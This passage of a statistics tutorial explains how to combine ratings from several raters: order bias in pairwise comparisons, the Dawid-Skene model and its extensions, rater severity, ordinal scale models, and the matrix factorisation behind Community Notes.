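This may not matter for a ranking. *Command A* counts a tie as half a win, so A's win rate would be 60% in both cases. But if people who see a tie tend to pick the longer answer, forced choices will make longer answers look better than they are. A tie option avoids this bias and shows how many people have no preference.

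Many raters also favour the option they see first, or the one they see last. Let d be the log-odds that a rater without such a habit would choose A over B, and let b be the advantage of coming first. The log-odds of choosing A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when B does. If we collect ratings in only one order, we can't separate d from b. With ratings in both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds is the preference, d, and half their difference is the order bias, b. This also works when raters can call a tie, provided we calculate the odds from the votes for A and B alone.

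For example, suppose raters choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so the preference for A (d) and the order bias (b) are both 0.69, and without order bias raters would choose A 67% of the time. Averaging the two percentages gives 65%, because averaging over both orders stops the bias from favouring either answer but pulls the result towards 50%. A rater who always picks the first answer ends up at 50%, whatever the quality of the answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined AI raters and found that order decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%.

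The calculation assumes that the order bias is the same for all pairs it covers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that an AI rater favoured the second statement in one study but showed almost no overall bias in another, so it is safer to estimate the bias separately for each kind of question.

Randomising the order of the two answers, as in *Command A*, is often enough for human raters, who might remember a pair if they saw it twice. About half the raters then see each order, and if the researchers record which answer came first, a model can estimate the raters' average order bias from many pairs. The order must also be unrelated to quality. In *PerSo* (2026), the correct answer came second in most of the items that people saw, so a high share of votes for the second answer could come from good judgement or order bias.

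## Category labels and the errors of each rater

When several people label the same items, we can use their agreement to estimate how accurate each person is, and then give the more accurate people more weight. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally common. The first rater is right 90% of the time and says yes. The other two are right 60% of the time and say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the answer is yes is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority says no.

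On a logarithmic scale, a rater who is right with probability p contributes a vote of weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for the first rater and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six of them to outvote her. A rater who is right half the time has no weight, and an answer from someone who is usually wrong counts towards the opposite answer. If all three were equally accurate, the result would be the same as a majority vote.

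This calculation requires the raters' accuracies, which we seldom know. The Dawid-Skene model lets us estimate them and the true labels together.

### The model

Let πₖ be the share of items whose true label is k. Each rater j has an error matrix, in which eⱼ(l | k) is the probability that the rater gives label l when the true label is k. The model assumes that raters make their errors independently once we know the true label. If yᵢⱼ is the label that rater j gave item i, the likelihood of all the labels is

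∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ eⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k).

For each item, we take every possible true label, multiply its frequency by the probability of each rater's label given that true label, and add up the results. We then multiply these sums across all items. If a rater skipped an item, we leave out that rater's factor, so the model also works when each rater has labelled only some of the items.

An error matrix can show differences between raters that a single accuracy figure would not. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied the model to the ratings of five dentists who checked X-rays for decay. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. According to the model, the first four dentists recognised healthy teeth well but missed more decay than the fifth, who gave more false alarms. The fifth dentist's ratings are therefore more trustworthy for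 teeth rated healthy than for teeth rated decayed.

Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, a university lecture, gives an example with three labels. An expert calls a text positive, and two other raters call it negative. The expert gives the right label 92% of the time and each wrong one 4% of the time. The second rater overuses "negative", choosing it for 50% of positive texts, 70% of negative ones and 60% of neutral ones. The third picks a label at random. If 45% of all texts are positive, 35% negative and 20% neutral, we get

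- positive: 0.45 × 0.92 × 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.0683
- negative: 0.35 × 0.04 × 0.70 × 0.33 = 0.0032
- neutral: 0.20 × 0.04 × 0.60 × 0.33 = 0.0016

After rescaling, the text has a 93% probability of being positive. The random rater has no influence, and the second rater has little because he would probably have said "negative" even if the text were positive.

Zhao suggests training classifiers on these probabilities as soft labels. Peterson and colleagues also used soft labels, but made theirs from the share of people who chose each category. The 93% here is our confidence in a single true answer, not the share of raters who called this text positive, which was only one in three.

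### Estimating labels and errors together

If we knew the true labels, we could count each rater's errors. If we knew the error matrices, we could calculate the probability of each true label, as above. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations. Let Tᵢ(k) be the current probability that item i has true label k.

1. Start with the majority vote, setting Tᵢ(k) to 1 for the majority's label and 0 for the others.
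2. Estimate the error matrices and class frequencies (the M-step). To get eⱼ(l | k), add up Tᵢ(k) over the items to which rater j gave label l, and divide by the sum of Tᵢ(k) over all items that rater j labelled. The frequency πₖ is the average of Tᵢ(k) over all items.
3. Recalculate the label probabilities (the E-step). For each item and each k, multiply πₖ by the eⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) of all its raters, then divide by the sum of these products over all possible labels.
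4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities hardly change.

Suppose raters A, B and C have each labelled the same 20 items:

| A, B, C | Items | Majority | P(yes) after one update | P(yes) at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 5 | yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | yes | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | no | 0.36 | 0.72 |
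| no, yes, no | 2 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| no, no, yes | 2 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| no, no, no | 5 | no | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The majority says yes to 10 items. Of these, A said yes to 9, and B and C to 8 each. The numbers for "no" are the same, so the first M-step gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and both classes have a frequency of 0.5. For the item that only A called yes, the product for yes is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018, and for no it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability of yes rises from 0 to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.032) = 0.36. It then rises to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52 in the next three rounds and eventually settles at 0.72, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

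It may seem odd that we can measure accuracy without knowing any true answers. In this example, we can do so directly from how often each pair of raters agrees. Let m = 2p − 1 for a rater with accuracy p, so m is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. If errors are independent, twice the agreement rate of two raters, minus 1, equals the product of their values of m. A agrees with B on 14 of the 20 items and with C on 14, while B and C agree on 12. The three products are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives

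m_A² = 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8.

So m_A is 0.89 and A's accuracy is 95%, while B and C are each right 72% of the time. With only two raters, we would have a single agreement rate and couldn't tell which was more accurate.

The result is fragile with so few items. If the table had one more item rated "yes, no, no" and one more rated "no, yes, yes", all three raters would appear equally accurate, and the model's labels would match the majority on every item.

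### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

Dawid and Skene tried the model on data from five anaesthetists who graded the fitness of 45 patients for surgery on a four-point scale. The anaesthetists worked from a standard form filled in for each patient. Anaesthetist A graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others graded them once, for a total of 315 grades. All seven grades were identical for 16 patients. A gave 32 patients the same grade all three times.

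The original fit put 18 patients in class 1, 19 in class 2, 5 in class 3 and 3 in class 4. If we count the grades against these classes, we get the following shares of correct grades:

| Estimated true class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 patients) | 48/54 | 15/18 | 18/18 | 17/18 | 18/18 |
| 2 (19 patients) | 50/57 | 12/19 | 15/19 | 16/19 | 14/19 |
| 3 (5 patients) | 10/15 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
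| 4 (3 patients) | 4/9 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Anaesthetist B often graded class 2 patients as 3 but made no errors in classes 3 and 4, though the estimates for those two classes rest on very few patients. Almost all the anaesthetists' errors were one grade off, even though the model ignores the order of the grades.

Pullin and colleagues later fitted the model with a prior and calculated the posterior instead of the single most likely set of values. They found almost no uncertainty about 40 of the patients. Four of the other five show how the methods can differ:

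| Patient | A's three grades | B, C, D, E | Majority of the seven | Original fit | Fit with a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | tie of 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The original fit differs from the majority on patients 2 and 36. B never gave a 4 to any of the five patients in class 3, so the estimated probability that he would is 0. But B graded patients 2 and 36 as 4, and that factor of 0 makes the whole product for class 3 equal to 0. Patient 2 therefore has probability 0 of being in class 3, although five of the patient's seven grades were 3s. Five patients are too few to show that B would never make this mistake.

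The prior prevents this. Pullin and colleagues add eight imaginary grades to each row of the error matrix, 60% of them correct. With four classes, each of the three wrong grades gets about 1.07 of the eight. If a rater gave none of five class 3 patients a 4, the estimated probability of that error is then about 1.07/13, or 8%, instead of 0. In their fit, patient 2 has a 98% probability of belonging to class 3.

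Patient 12 shows a different problem. All four of A's colleagues gave this patient a 3 or a 4, but the fit with a prior puts the patient in class 2, probably because A gave a 2 three times. The model treats these grades as three independent pieces of evidence. If A misjudged something on the form in the same way each time, the three grades are closer to one piece of evidence. A vote with one grade per anaesthetist would put the patient in class 3.

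### Raters with few labels

An error matrix for four classes contains 12 free numbers, because each of its four rows must add up to 1. With ten classes there are 90. Many raters in online projects label too few items for us to estimate so many numbers.

We give each rater a separate error matrix because a single shared matrix would remove the differences we want to find. *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Paun and Simpson, 2021) compares the two approaches on 800 pairs of sentences, where raters judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Separate matrices gave the experts' label for 743 pairs, compared with 709 for a shared matrix.

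Hierarchical models are a compromise. They assume that the raters' error matrices vary around a common average, which the model estimates along with everything else. In the version that Pullin and colleagues describe, each rater has a number γⱼ(l | k) for every combination of true label and given label, with

γⱼ(l | k) ~ Normal(μ(l | k), σ(l | k)),

eⱼ(l | k) = exp γⱼ(l | k) / Σₘ exp γⱼ(m | k).

Here μ describes the typical rater and σ how much raters differ. The second line turns the numbers in each row into probabilities that add up to 1. The fewer labels a rater has given, the closer their estimate stays to the typical rater's, through the same shrinkage that affected item A's two approvals earlier. Suppose the average accuracy is 80% and counts as much as ten labels. A newcomer with three correct labels out of three then gets an estimate of 11/13, or 85%, and someone with 270 correct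 out of 300 gets 278/310, or 90%.

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, Carpenter (2011) applied such a model to judgements of whether documents were relevant to a search. He also estimated the share of relevant documents separately for each search topic, again with a common average. Without this, a model might predict as many relevant documents for an obscure topic as for a popular one.

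A single average can be misleading if there are distinct kinds of rater. Paun and Simpson describe a model by Venanzi and colleagues that sorts raters into communities and pulls the estimates for each rater towards their community's average. On the 800 sentence pairs, it placed 88% of the raters in one community, which recognised 92% of the positive cases and 87% of the negative ones. The remaining 12% leaned towards "no" and recognised only 37% of the positive cases.

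We can also simplify the error matrix by assuming that each rater has one accuracy for each true label and chooses all the wrong labels equally often. With four classes, this requires four numbers for each rater instead of 12. The simpler model fails to describe people who confuse particular classes. Pullin and colleagues' figures show that the full model predicted the anaesthetists' grades better (a difference in log score of 11.7, with a standard error of 3.2), though they write that the simpler one was slightly preferred.

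### Raters who answer without looking

Paid online raters sometimes click through a task without reading the items. Researchers call raters who do this spammers, and counting their correct answers may not identify them. If 90% of comments are harmless, someone who always clicks "harmless" is right 90% of the time.

MACE, a model that Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, separates knowledge from habit. On each item, rater j knows the answer with probability tⱼ and gives it. Otherwise the rater draws a label from a personal distribution sⱼ, whatever the item is. The error matrix becomes

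eⱼ(l | k) = tⱼ × [l = k] + (1 − tⱼ) × sⱼ(l),

where [l = k] is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. Suppose a rater knows the answer 20% of the time and otherwise clicks "harmless" in nine cases out of ten. She calls harmless comments harmless with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and harmful ones with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Her "harmless" is therefore very weak evidence, with odds of 0.92 to 0.72. Her rare "harmful" is more informative, because she gives it to 28% of harmful comments and only 8% of harmless ones.

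MACE needs only as many numbers per rater as there are labels, so it suits sparse data. It needs so few because it assumes that a rater's mistakes don't depend on the true label. It therefore can't describe a rater who often labels wolves as dogs but never labels cats as dogs. Paun and Simpson compared MACE with the Dawid-Skene model on the sentence pairs, which had only two possible labels, and found that their inferred labels matched on every pair.

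### Items that are harder than others

So far, we have assumed that a rater's chance of making a mistake depends only on the true label. But a blurred photograph of a wolf is harder to label than a sharp one. If we ignore this, we will often be too confident about the hard items.

Suppose half of the items are easy, with every rater right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with every rater right 65% of the time. If five raters split three to two on a yes-or-no question, a model that uses the average accuracy of 80% gives the majority's answer an 80% probability of being right. But almost all such splits come from hard items, and the majority is right in only 66% of them. The votes alone can reveal that the model is missing something, because all five raters would agree on 45% of the items, whereas a constant accuracy of 80% predicts 33%. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing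 with Difficulty*, argue that the Dawid-Skene model fails to reproduce such features of real ratings. They add parameters for each item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, multiplies the rater's ability by the item's easiness. With the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, it gives

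P(rater j labels item i correctly) = σ(θⱼ × wᵢ),

where θⱼ is the ability and wᵢ, which is always positive, is the easiness. If wᵢ is 1, raters with abilities of 1 and 3 are right 73% and 95% of the time. If wᵢ is 0.1, the figures are 52% and 57%. On very hard items, even the best raters are therefore reduced to guessing.

Item response models, which come from educational testing, subtract the difficulty instead. The version with all the usual parameters is

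P(rater j labels item i correctly) = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)).

The guessing parameter cᵢ is the accuracy of a rater with very low ability. The difficulty bᵢ is the ability at which a rater's accuracy is halfway between cᵢ and 1. The discrimination aᵢ determines how quickly accuracy rises with ability, and it would be low for a badly worded question because skill hardly helps. Setting cᵢ to 0 and aᵢ to 1 gives the Rasch model, in which accuracy depends only on ability and difficulty.

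These models treat hard yes-or-no questions differently from GLAD. When cᵢ is 0, aᵢ is 1 and the difficulty is 2, raters with abilities of 1 and 3 are right 27% and 73% of the time. The weaker rater does worse than a coin toss, as people do on trick questions. On such an item, a few able raters can be right against a large majority. Setting cᵢ to 0.5 removes this possibility, and the two raters are right 63% and 87% of the time.

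Neither formula predicts which wrong label a rater will choose when there are more than two labels. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, therefore combine item response models with error matrices. The formula gives the probability of a correct label, and the rater's matrix divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. They tested item response models on six datasets with true labels supplied by experts. On most of the datasets, the abilities and difficulties estimated without the true labels correlated highly with those estimated using them. The abilities and difficulties seemed harder to recover as the models gained parameters.

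A model with a difficulty parameter still treats one kind of skill as applying to all items. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item and raters who are each expert in only one type. The Dawid-Skene model gave most of the weight to the experts in one type and mislabelled items of the other, while majority vote performed well.

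### Mistakes that raters share

People make mistakes on the same items partly because some items are harder than others. They may also have learned the task from the same misleading example or copied from each other. The Dawid-Skene model would then count their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 60% of the time and always give the same answer. A agrees with each of them on 58% of items, and they agree with each other on 100%. The calculation from pairs gives

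m_A² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, so m_A = 0.16.

We would conclude that A is right 58% of the time and that B and C never make a mistake. More items would only make us surer of this. Real raters seldom copy each other perfectly, but weaker dependence distorts the estimates in the same direction. The human raters in Chen and colleagues' study of AI answers, for example, probably shared some of their mistakes on hard sentences. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found the same problem with language models that check claims. The Dawid-Skene model was supposed to give an upper limit on how often two language models agree on a false claim, but some pairs exceeded it.

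If some items are hard for everyone, adding difficulty to the model accounts for part of the dependence between raters' errors. Adding difficulty doesn't help when only B and C share a misunderstanding. If we know they share it, we can count them as one rater, but that leaves two raters and one agreement rate, 58%. That rate fits accuracies of 90% and 60%, but also 70% and 70%. To tell these apart, we would need a third rater who makes independent mistakes.

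We can also include some items with known answers. With a hundred of them, we would find that B and C are right about 60% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The model would still count their shared answer twice, but this does less harm than wrong accuracies. If A says yes and B and C say no, the model gives yes a probability of 80%, compared with 86% if it counted their answer once.

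### Labels that swap meanings

The calculation from pairs gives only the square of m_A, so m_A could be −0.89 or 0.89. In our table of 20 items, the labels fit equally well if A is right 5% of the time, B and C are right 28% of the time, and every probable "yes" is really a "no". We can't find out which version is true by collecting more labels, because both versions would still have the same likelihood. Four classes can be renamed in 24 ways, all with the same likelihood.

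Common sense rules out the version in which everyone is usually wrong, but we have to build that assumption into the method. Starting EM from the majority vote, as Wullschleger and colleagues do, usually leads to the sensible version. A prior that favours accurate raters has the same effect. Pullin and colleagues' prior assumes about 60% correct labels, which they consider too optimistic for a task with a hundred categories. Items with known answers prevent the classes from changing places more directly, because we keep the probability of the known label at 1 in the E-step. Carpenter combined known answers with priors on the raters' accuracy.

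These remedies fail if most people share the same misconception. The majority vote then gives the model wrong answers to start from, and a prior that assumes accurate raters supports them. Only known answers can correct the mistake, and they have to include the kind of item that people get wrong.

### A minority with a valid view

The model treats a rater as inaccurate when their labels differ from the estimated truth, which is based mostly on the other raters' labels. Someone who applies a different but reasonable standard therefore gets a poor error matrix, and the model gives their labels less weight, whereas a majority vote counts every rater equally.

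Suppose ten people say whether a joke is offensive. Two of them belong to the group that the joke is about, and they have often disagreed with the other eight on similar jokes. The model has estimated their accuracy at 40% and that of the others at 80%. Both call this joke offensive and the other eight split four to four, so the vote is six to four for "offensive". In the model, the votes of the eight cancel out and those of the two give odds of (0.4/0.6)², so the probability that the joke is offensive is only 31%. Because the model estimates that the two are usually wrong, it counts their votes as evidence that the joke is not offensive.

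Grouping raters into communities doesn't stop a model from treating real disagreement as error if the model still assumes one true label for everyone. It would describe two people who consistently object to the same jokes as a community with a bias. Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG model avoids this by giving each group its own true label, provided that researchers know which groups matter. If they don't, they can at least look at the items on which low-scoring raters disagree with the rest before discarding anyone's labels, since random clicking would look different from consistent objections to the same jokes.

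Expert labels may not settle such questions either. For *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and fact checkers reviewed possible errors in medical texts, and sometimes two of them reviewed the same passage. Their agreement was low enough that the paper recommends treating their judgements as another view of the data rather than as the truth. If we fix the model's labels to one expert's answers, we measure how often each rater agrees with that expert.

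## Scores on a scale, strict raters and few ratings

A score from 1 to 5 can be slightly or badly wrong, so a model of scores has to describe how large raters' errors are as well as how often they occur. In the simplest model, each item's quality q is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and each score equals q plus normally distributed noise with variance σ².

### Items with few ratings

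If an item has n scores with a mean of ȳ, the posterior density of its quality is proportional to

exp(−(q − μ)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−n(q − ȳ)²/(2σ²)).

The first factor is the prior and the second is the likelihood. Their product peaks where (q − μ)/τ² equals n(ȳ − q)/σ². If we write k for σ²/τ² and solve for q, we get

q̂ = (nȳ + kμ)/(n + k).

So we average the item's own scores with k imaginary ratings at the overall mean, much as we added imaginary approvals and rejections in the beta-binomial calculation. The posterior is again normal, with standard deviation σ/√(n + k).

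In one example, the overall mean is 3.5, the item variance is 0.25 and the noise variance is 1, so k is 4. Item A has two scores, both 5, and item B has fifty scores that average 4.3. A's estimate falls from 5.0 to (10 + 14)/6 = 4.0, while B's only falls from 4.3 to (215 + 14)/54 = 4.24, so B now ranks first. The posterior standard deviations are 0.41 for A and 0.14 for B, and A still has a 29% chance of being the better item.

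We can estimate the variances from the ratings themselves. Differences between scores for the same item show how large the noise is. If many items have ten ratings each and their means have a variance of 0.35, noise explains 1/10 of a point of that, which leaves 0.25 for real differences between items. With few items, these estimates can be far off, and the ranking may depend on them:

| Prior | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
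|---|---|---|
| Overall mean 3.5, item variance 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| Overall mean 3.0, item variance 0.25 | 3.67 | 4.20 |
| Overall mean 3.5, item variance 1 | 4.50 | 4.28 |

If the overall mean is wrong, each item's estimate is off by k/(n + k) of that error, which is 67% for A and 7% for B. An error in the item variance changes k. If items differ more than we assumed, we pull A's estimate down too far, which is enough in this example to change the order of A and B.

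Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error. Their data were AI systems' successes and failures on tests, but the weights follow the same formula. When the prior counted as two observations, moving its mean from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the prediction after 31 results by less than 0.05 and hardly affected its accuracy. A prior that counted as 32 observations did more lasting harm, raising the squared error after 31 results from 0.174 to 0.192. Prior means calculated from millions of earlier results did no better on average than a prior mean of 0.5.

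Even with the right prior, shrinkage doesn't improve every estimate. For items with two ratings, the expected squared error of the plain mean is 0.5, and shrinkage reduces it to 0.17 on average. But it makes the estimate worse for items whose true quality is more than one point from the overall mean, about one item in twenty. A new item with a true quality of 5 would get an estimate of about 4.0 after two ratings. With fifty ratings per item, shrinkage only reduces the average squared error from 0.020 to 0.019, so the plain mean is almost as good. If all items have the same number of ratings, this kind of shrinkage never changes their order.

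### Strict raters

To allow for severity, we add a rater effect to the item's quality and the noise. It is negative for strict raters and positive for lenient ones. Suppose we know from other items that Anna and Ben score half a point above the average rater, and Carla and David half a point below. Two essays get these four ratings:

| Essay | Rater | Score | Rater effect | Score minus effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
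| X | Anna | 4 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| X | Ben | 4 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| Y | Carla | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Y | David | 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The plain means are 4.0 for X and 3.5 for Y, so Y loses half a point because of who marked it. The corrected means are 3.5 for X and 4.0 for Y. Two ratings are still very few, so we can also shrink the corrected means with the numbers from the previous example. X then stays at 3.5, Y falls to 3.67, and the probability that Y is better is only 61%.

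Estimates of rater effects need shrinkage too. If severity has a variance of 0.09 and the noise has a variance of 1, the prior has the weight of about 11 ratings. A new rater whose first 11 scores average one point below what the items deserve then gets an estimated effect of about −0.5. This calculation treats the items' qualities as known, but in practice the model estimates them together with the rater effects, which is possible only if the raters' items overlap or if we assign items at random.

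Raters can also differ in how far they spread their scores. One person uses the whole scale, while another rarely leaves the middle. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, studied this with questions that have known answers. They asked 376 people for the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true, half of which were. If rater j gives a claim a probability of r, the corrected log-odds are

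ln(r/(1 − r))/cⱼ − bⱼ,

where cⱼ is the factor by which the rater exaggerates the evidence and bⱼ is a bias towards "true". For an unbiased rater with a c of 2, a stated 90% becomes 75%.

A single rater was correct about 62% of the time. With 100 ratings per claim, the plain average of the probabilities was correct about 75% of the time. Averaging the log-odds, which gives more weight to confident answers, raised this to about 77%, and correcting each person's answers separately before averaging raised it to about 82%. Applying the same correction to everyone brought no improvement, because dividing all the log-odds by the same number can't change the sign of their average.

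The individual corrections used the true answers to 600 claims, far more than most projects could provide. But a model that estimated people's habits and the truth of the claims together, without any known answers, did about as well. The experiment is good evidence that correcting for individual habits can beat a plain average, at least when each person has given hundreds of ratings.

### The many-facet Rasch model

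Essay markers often give separate scores for several criteria, such as grammar and argument, and some criteria are harder to do well on than others. The many-facet Rasch model extends Rasch's separation of ability from difficulty to this case. It places items, criteria and raters on one scale and describes the odds of getting a given score rather than the next lower one:

ln(P(score m)/P(score m − 1)) = θ − d − s − hₘ.

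Here θ is the item's quality, d is the criterion's difficulty, s is the rater's severity and hₘ is the difficulty of the step from m − 1 to m. A five-point scale has four steps. Kennedy and colleagues used a model like this in their hate-speech project, with the hatefulness of a comment in place of quality and survey questions in place of criteria.

If the steps are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and the criterion has difficulty 0, a rater with severity 0 gives an essay of quality 1 an average score of 3.87, and a rater with severity 1 gives it 3.00. For a better essay, of quality 2, the averages are 4.48 and 3.87. The same difference in severity lowers the average score by 0.87 points in the middle of the scale but only 0.61 near the top, where the lenient rater can't go much higher. The simple additive model would use the same correction for both essays.

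In exchange, the model assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything, which was not true of Zhang and Esposito's reviewers. We could give each rater a separate severity for each criterion, but then we would need enough ratings from each rater on each criterion.

### Why a five-point scale is not a ruler

Scores on a rating scale show the order of the categories but not how far apart they are. A person may give a 4 to anything decent and keep the 5 for the best thing they have seen all year, so the distance from 3 to 4 may not equal the distance from 4 to 5, as it would on a ruler.

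Cumulative models deal with this by estimating the boundaries. They assume that a rater has an impression of the item on a continuous scale and reports the category it falls into. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, describe the probability of each category as the area under the distribution of impressions between two thresholds. With thresholds t₁ to t₄ and an item of quality q,

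P(score ≤ m) = F(tₘ − q).

This model is called ordered probit if F is the cumulative normal distribution and ordered logit if F is the logistic function. The probability of a 4, for instance, is F(t₄ − q) − F(t₃ − q). To include severity, we can shift all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount or estimate separate thresholds for each rater. With two categories, each rater has a single threshold, as in the model Cucco and colleagues used for racist comments.

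The Rasch formula compares neighbouring categories, whereas a cumulative model splits the whole scale at each threshold. The tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) explains both, as well as sequential models, in which a rater moves up the scale one step at a time until deciding to stop.

### How much harm do plain means do?

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke checked three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed such ratings treated them as plain numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and differences in the wrong direction.

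We can see how with four imaginary films. Viewers' impressions of each film follow a normal distribution, and the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so the categories are evenly spaced. The films differ in the average and spread of these impressions.

| Film | Average impression | Standard deviation | Mean star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.07 |
| B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.83 |
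| D | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.48 |

Films B and C make the same average impression, but their mean ratings differ by 0.65. B and D have the same mean rating, although D makes a much better impression. A makes a better impression than B but has a lower mean rating. This happens because no one can give more than five stars. If a film divides its viewers, the low ratings reduce the mean, but the top ratings can't show how much the most enthusiastic viewers liked it. Collecting more ratings would only make us more confident in the wrong conclusion. Liddell and Kruschke also compared real star ratings of two films and found that a t-test and an ordered probit model gave strong evidence for opposite conclusions. The ordered probit model fitted the ratings much better.

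Many statisticians consider means good enough in practice. Schnuerch and colleagues cite Norman (2010) as a defender of ordinary tests for such data. Jones (2021) notes that researchers often use linear regression with little loss when a scale has five or more levels, and that a textbook by Gelman, Hill and Vehtari sometimes recommends it. Jones still favours ordinal models. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several questions did not reduce the problem, contrary to the common defence that averaging smooths out the uneven steps.

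The defenders are partly right when items differ only in their average impression, with the same spread and thresholds. A better average impression then always means a higher expected score, so means based on enough ratings put the items in the right order. But the means can still distort the size of the differences. For example, an AI system that improves equally on two kinds of task may seem to improve less on the one where its scores were already close to 5.

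When the spreads differ, it is less clear that the ordered probit model gives the answer we want. In the example, 58% of viewers give film A five stars, compared with 50% for film B. But 16% give A one or two stars, and almost nobody rates B that low. The model ranks A above B because it assumes that impressions above the top threshold follow the upper part of a normal curve, an assumption we can't confirm from the ratings. Someone choosing a film for a large group might sensibly pick B.

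For this reason, Schnuerch and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions before comparing any summary. In one of their invented examples, 100 Marines and 100 students say how often they feel sad, on a scale from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students have the higher mean, 3.62 against 2.75. But more Marines than students answer "always" (30 against 20), and more also answer "never" (40 against 5), so neither group is simply sadder than the other. A difference in means is easy to interpret when one group has at least as large a share of its answers above every possible cut-off as the other. Otherwise, we have to say which part of the distribution we care about.

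### Raters who differ in taste

A severe rater gives lower scores to everything. A rater with unusual taste gives higher scores to some items and lower scores to others, so we can't correct for taste by adding the same number to all of that person's scores. Matrix factorisation adds a product for this purpose:

predicted score = μ + rater's intercept + item's intercept + f(rater) × f(item).

The rater's intercept is leniency, the opposite of severity. The factors f can be positive or negative. If f measures a liking for action films, a fan and an action film both have positive factors, and their product raises the score. Someone who hates action has a negative factor, so the product lowers the score. The model estimates all the factors from the ratings, without information about what they mean. Their signs are arbitrary, because changing the sign of every factor leaves all the products the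 same.

The item's intercept is the model's estimate of its quality after accounting for raters' leniency and taste. Community Notes uses this number to decide which notes to show.

### How Community Notes selects notes

On the social network X, contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X publishes the code of its scoring algorithm and releases the ratings daily. A rating counts as 1 if the contributor finds the note helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The core model is the matrix factorisation above, with one factor per person and one per note. In most cases these factors seem to capture political viewpoint, although the algorithm doesn't take anyone's politics as an input.

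Suppose μ is 0.3, and raters have factors of +1 or −1 and no leniency of their own. Eight people on one side call a note helpful and two on the other side call it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.8. Its intercept i and factor f must satisfy 0.3 + i + f = 1 and 0.3 + i − f = 0, which gives i = 0.2 and f = 0.5. Another note gets an average of 0.75 from each side, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.45. Although its average is lower, the second note has the higher intercept because both sides find it helpful.

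The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large values. The algorithm chooses the intercepts and factors that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a multiple of the squared intercepts and factors. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the multiples as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Because the penalty on factors is only a fifth as large, the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

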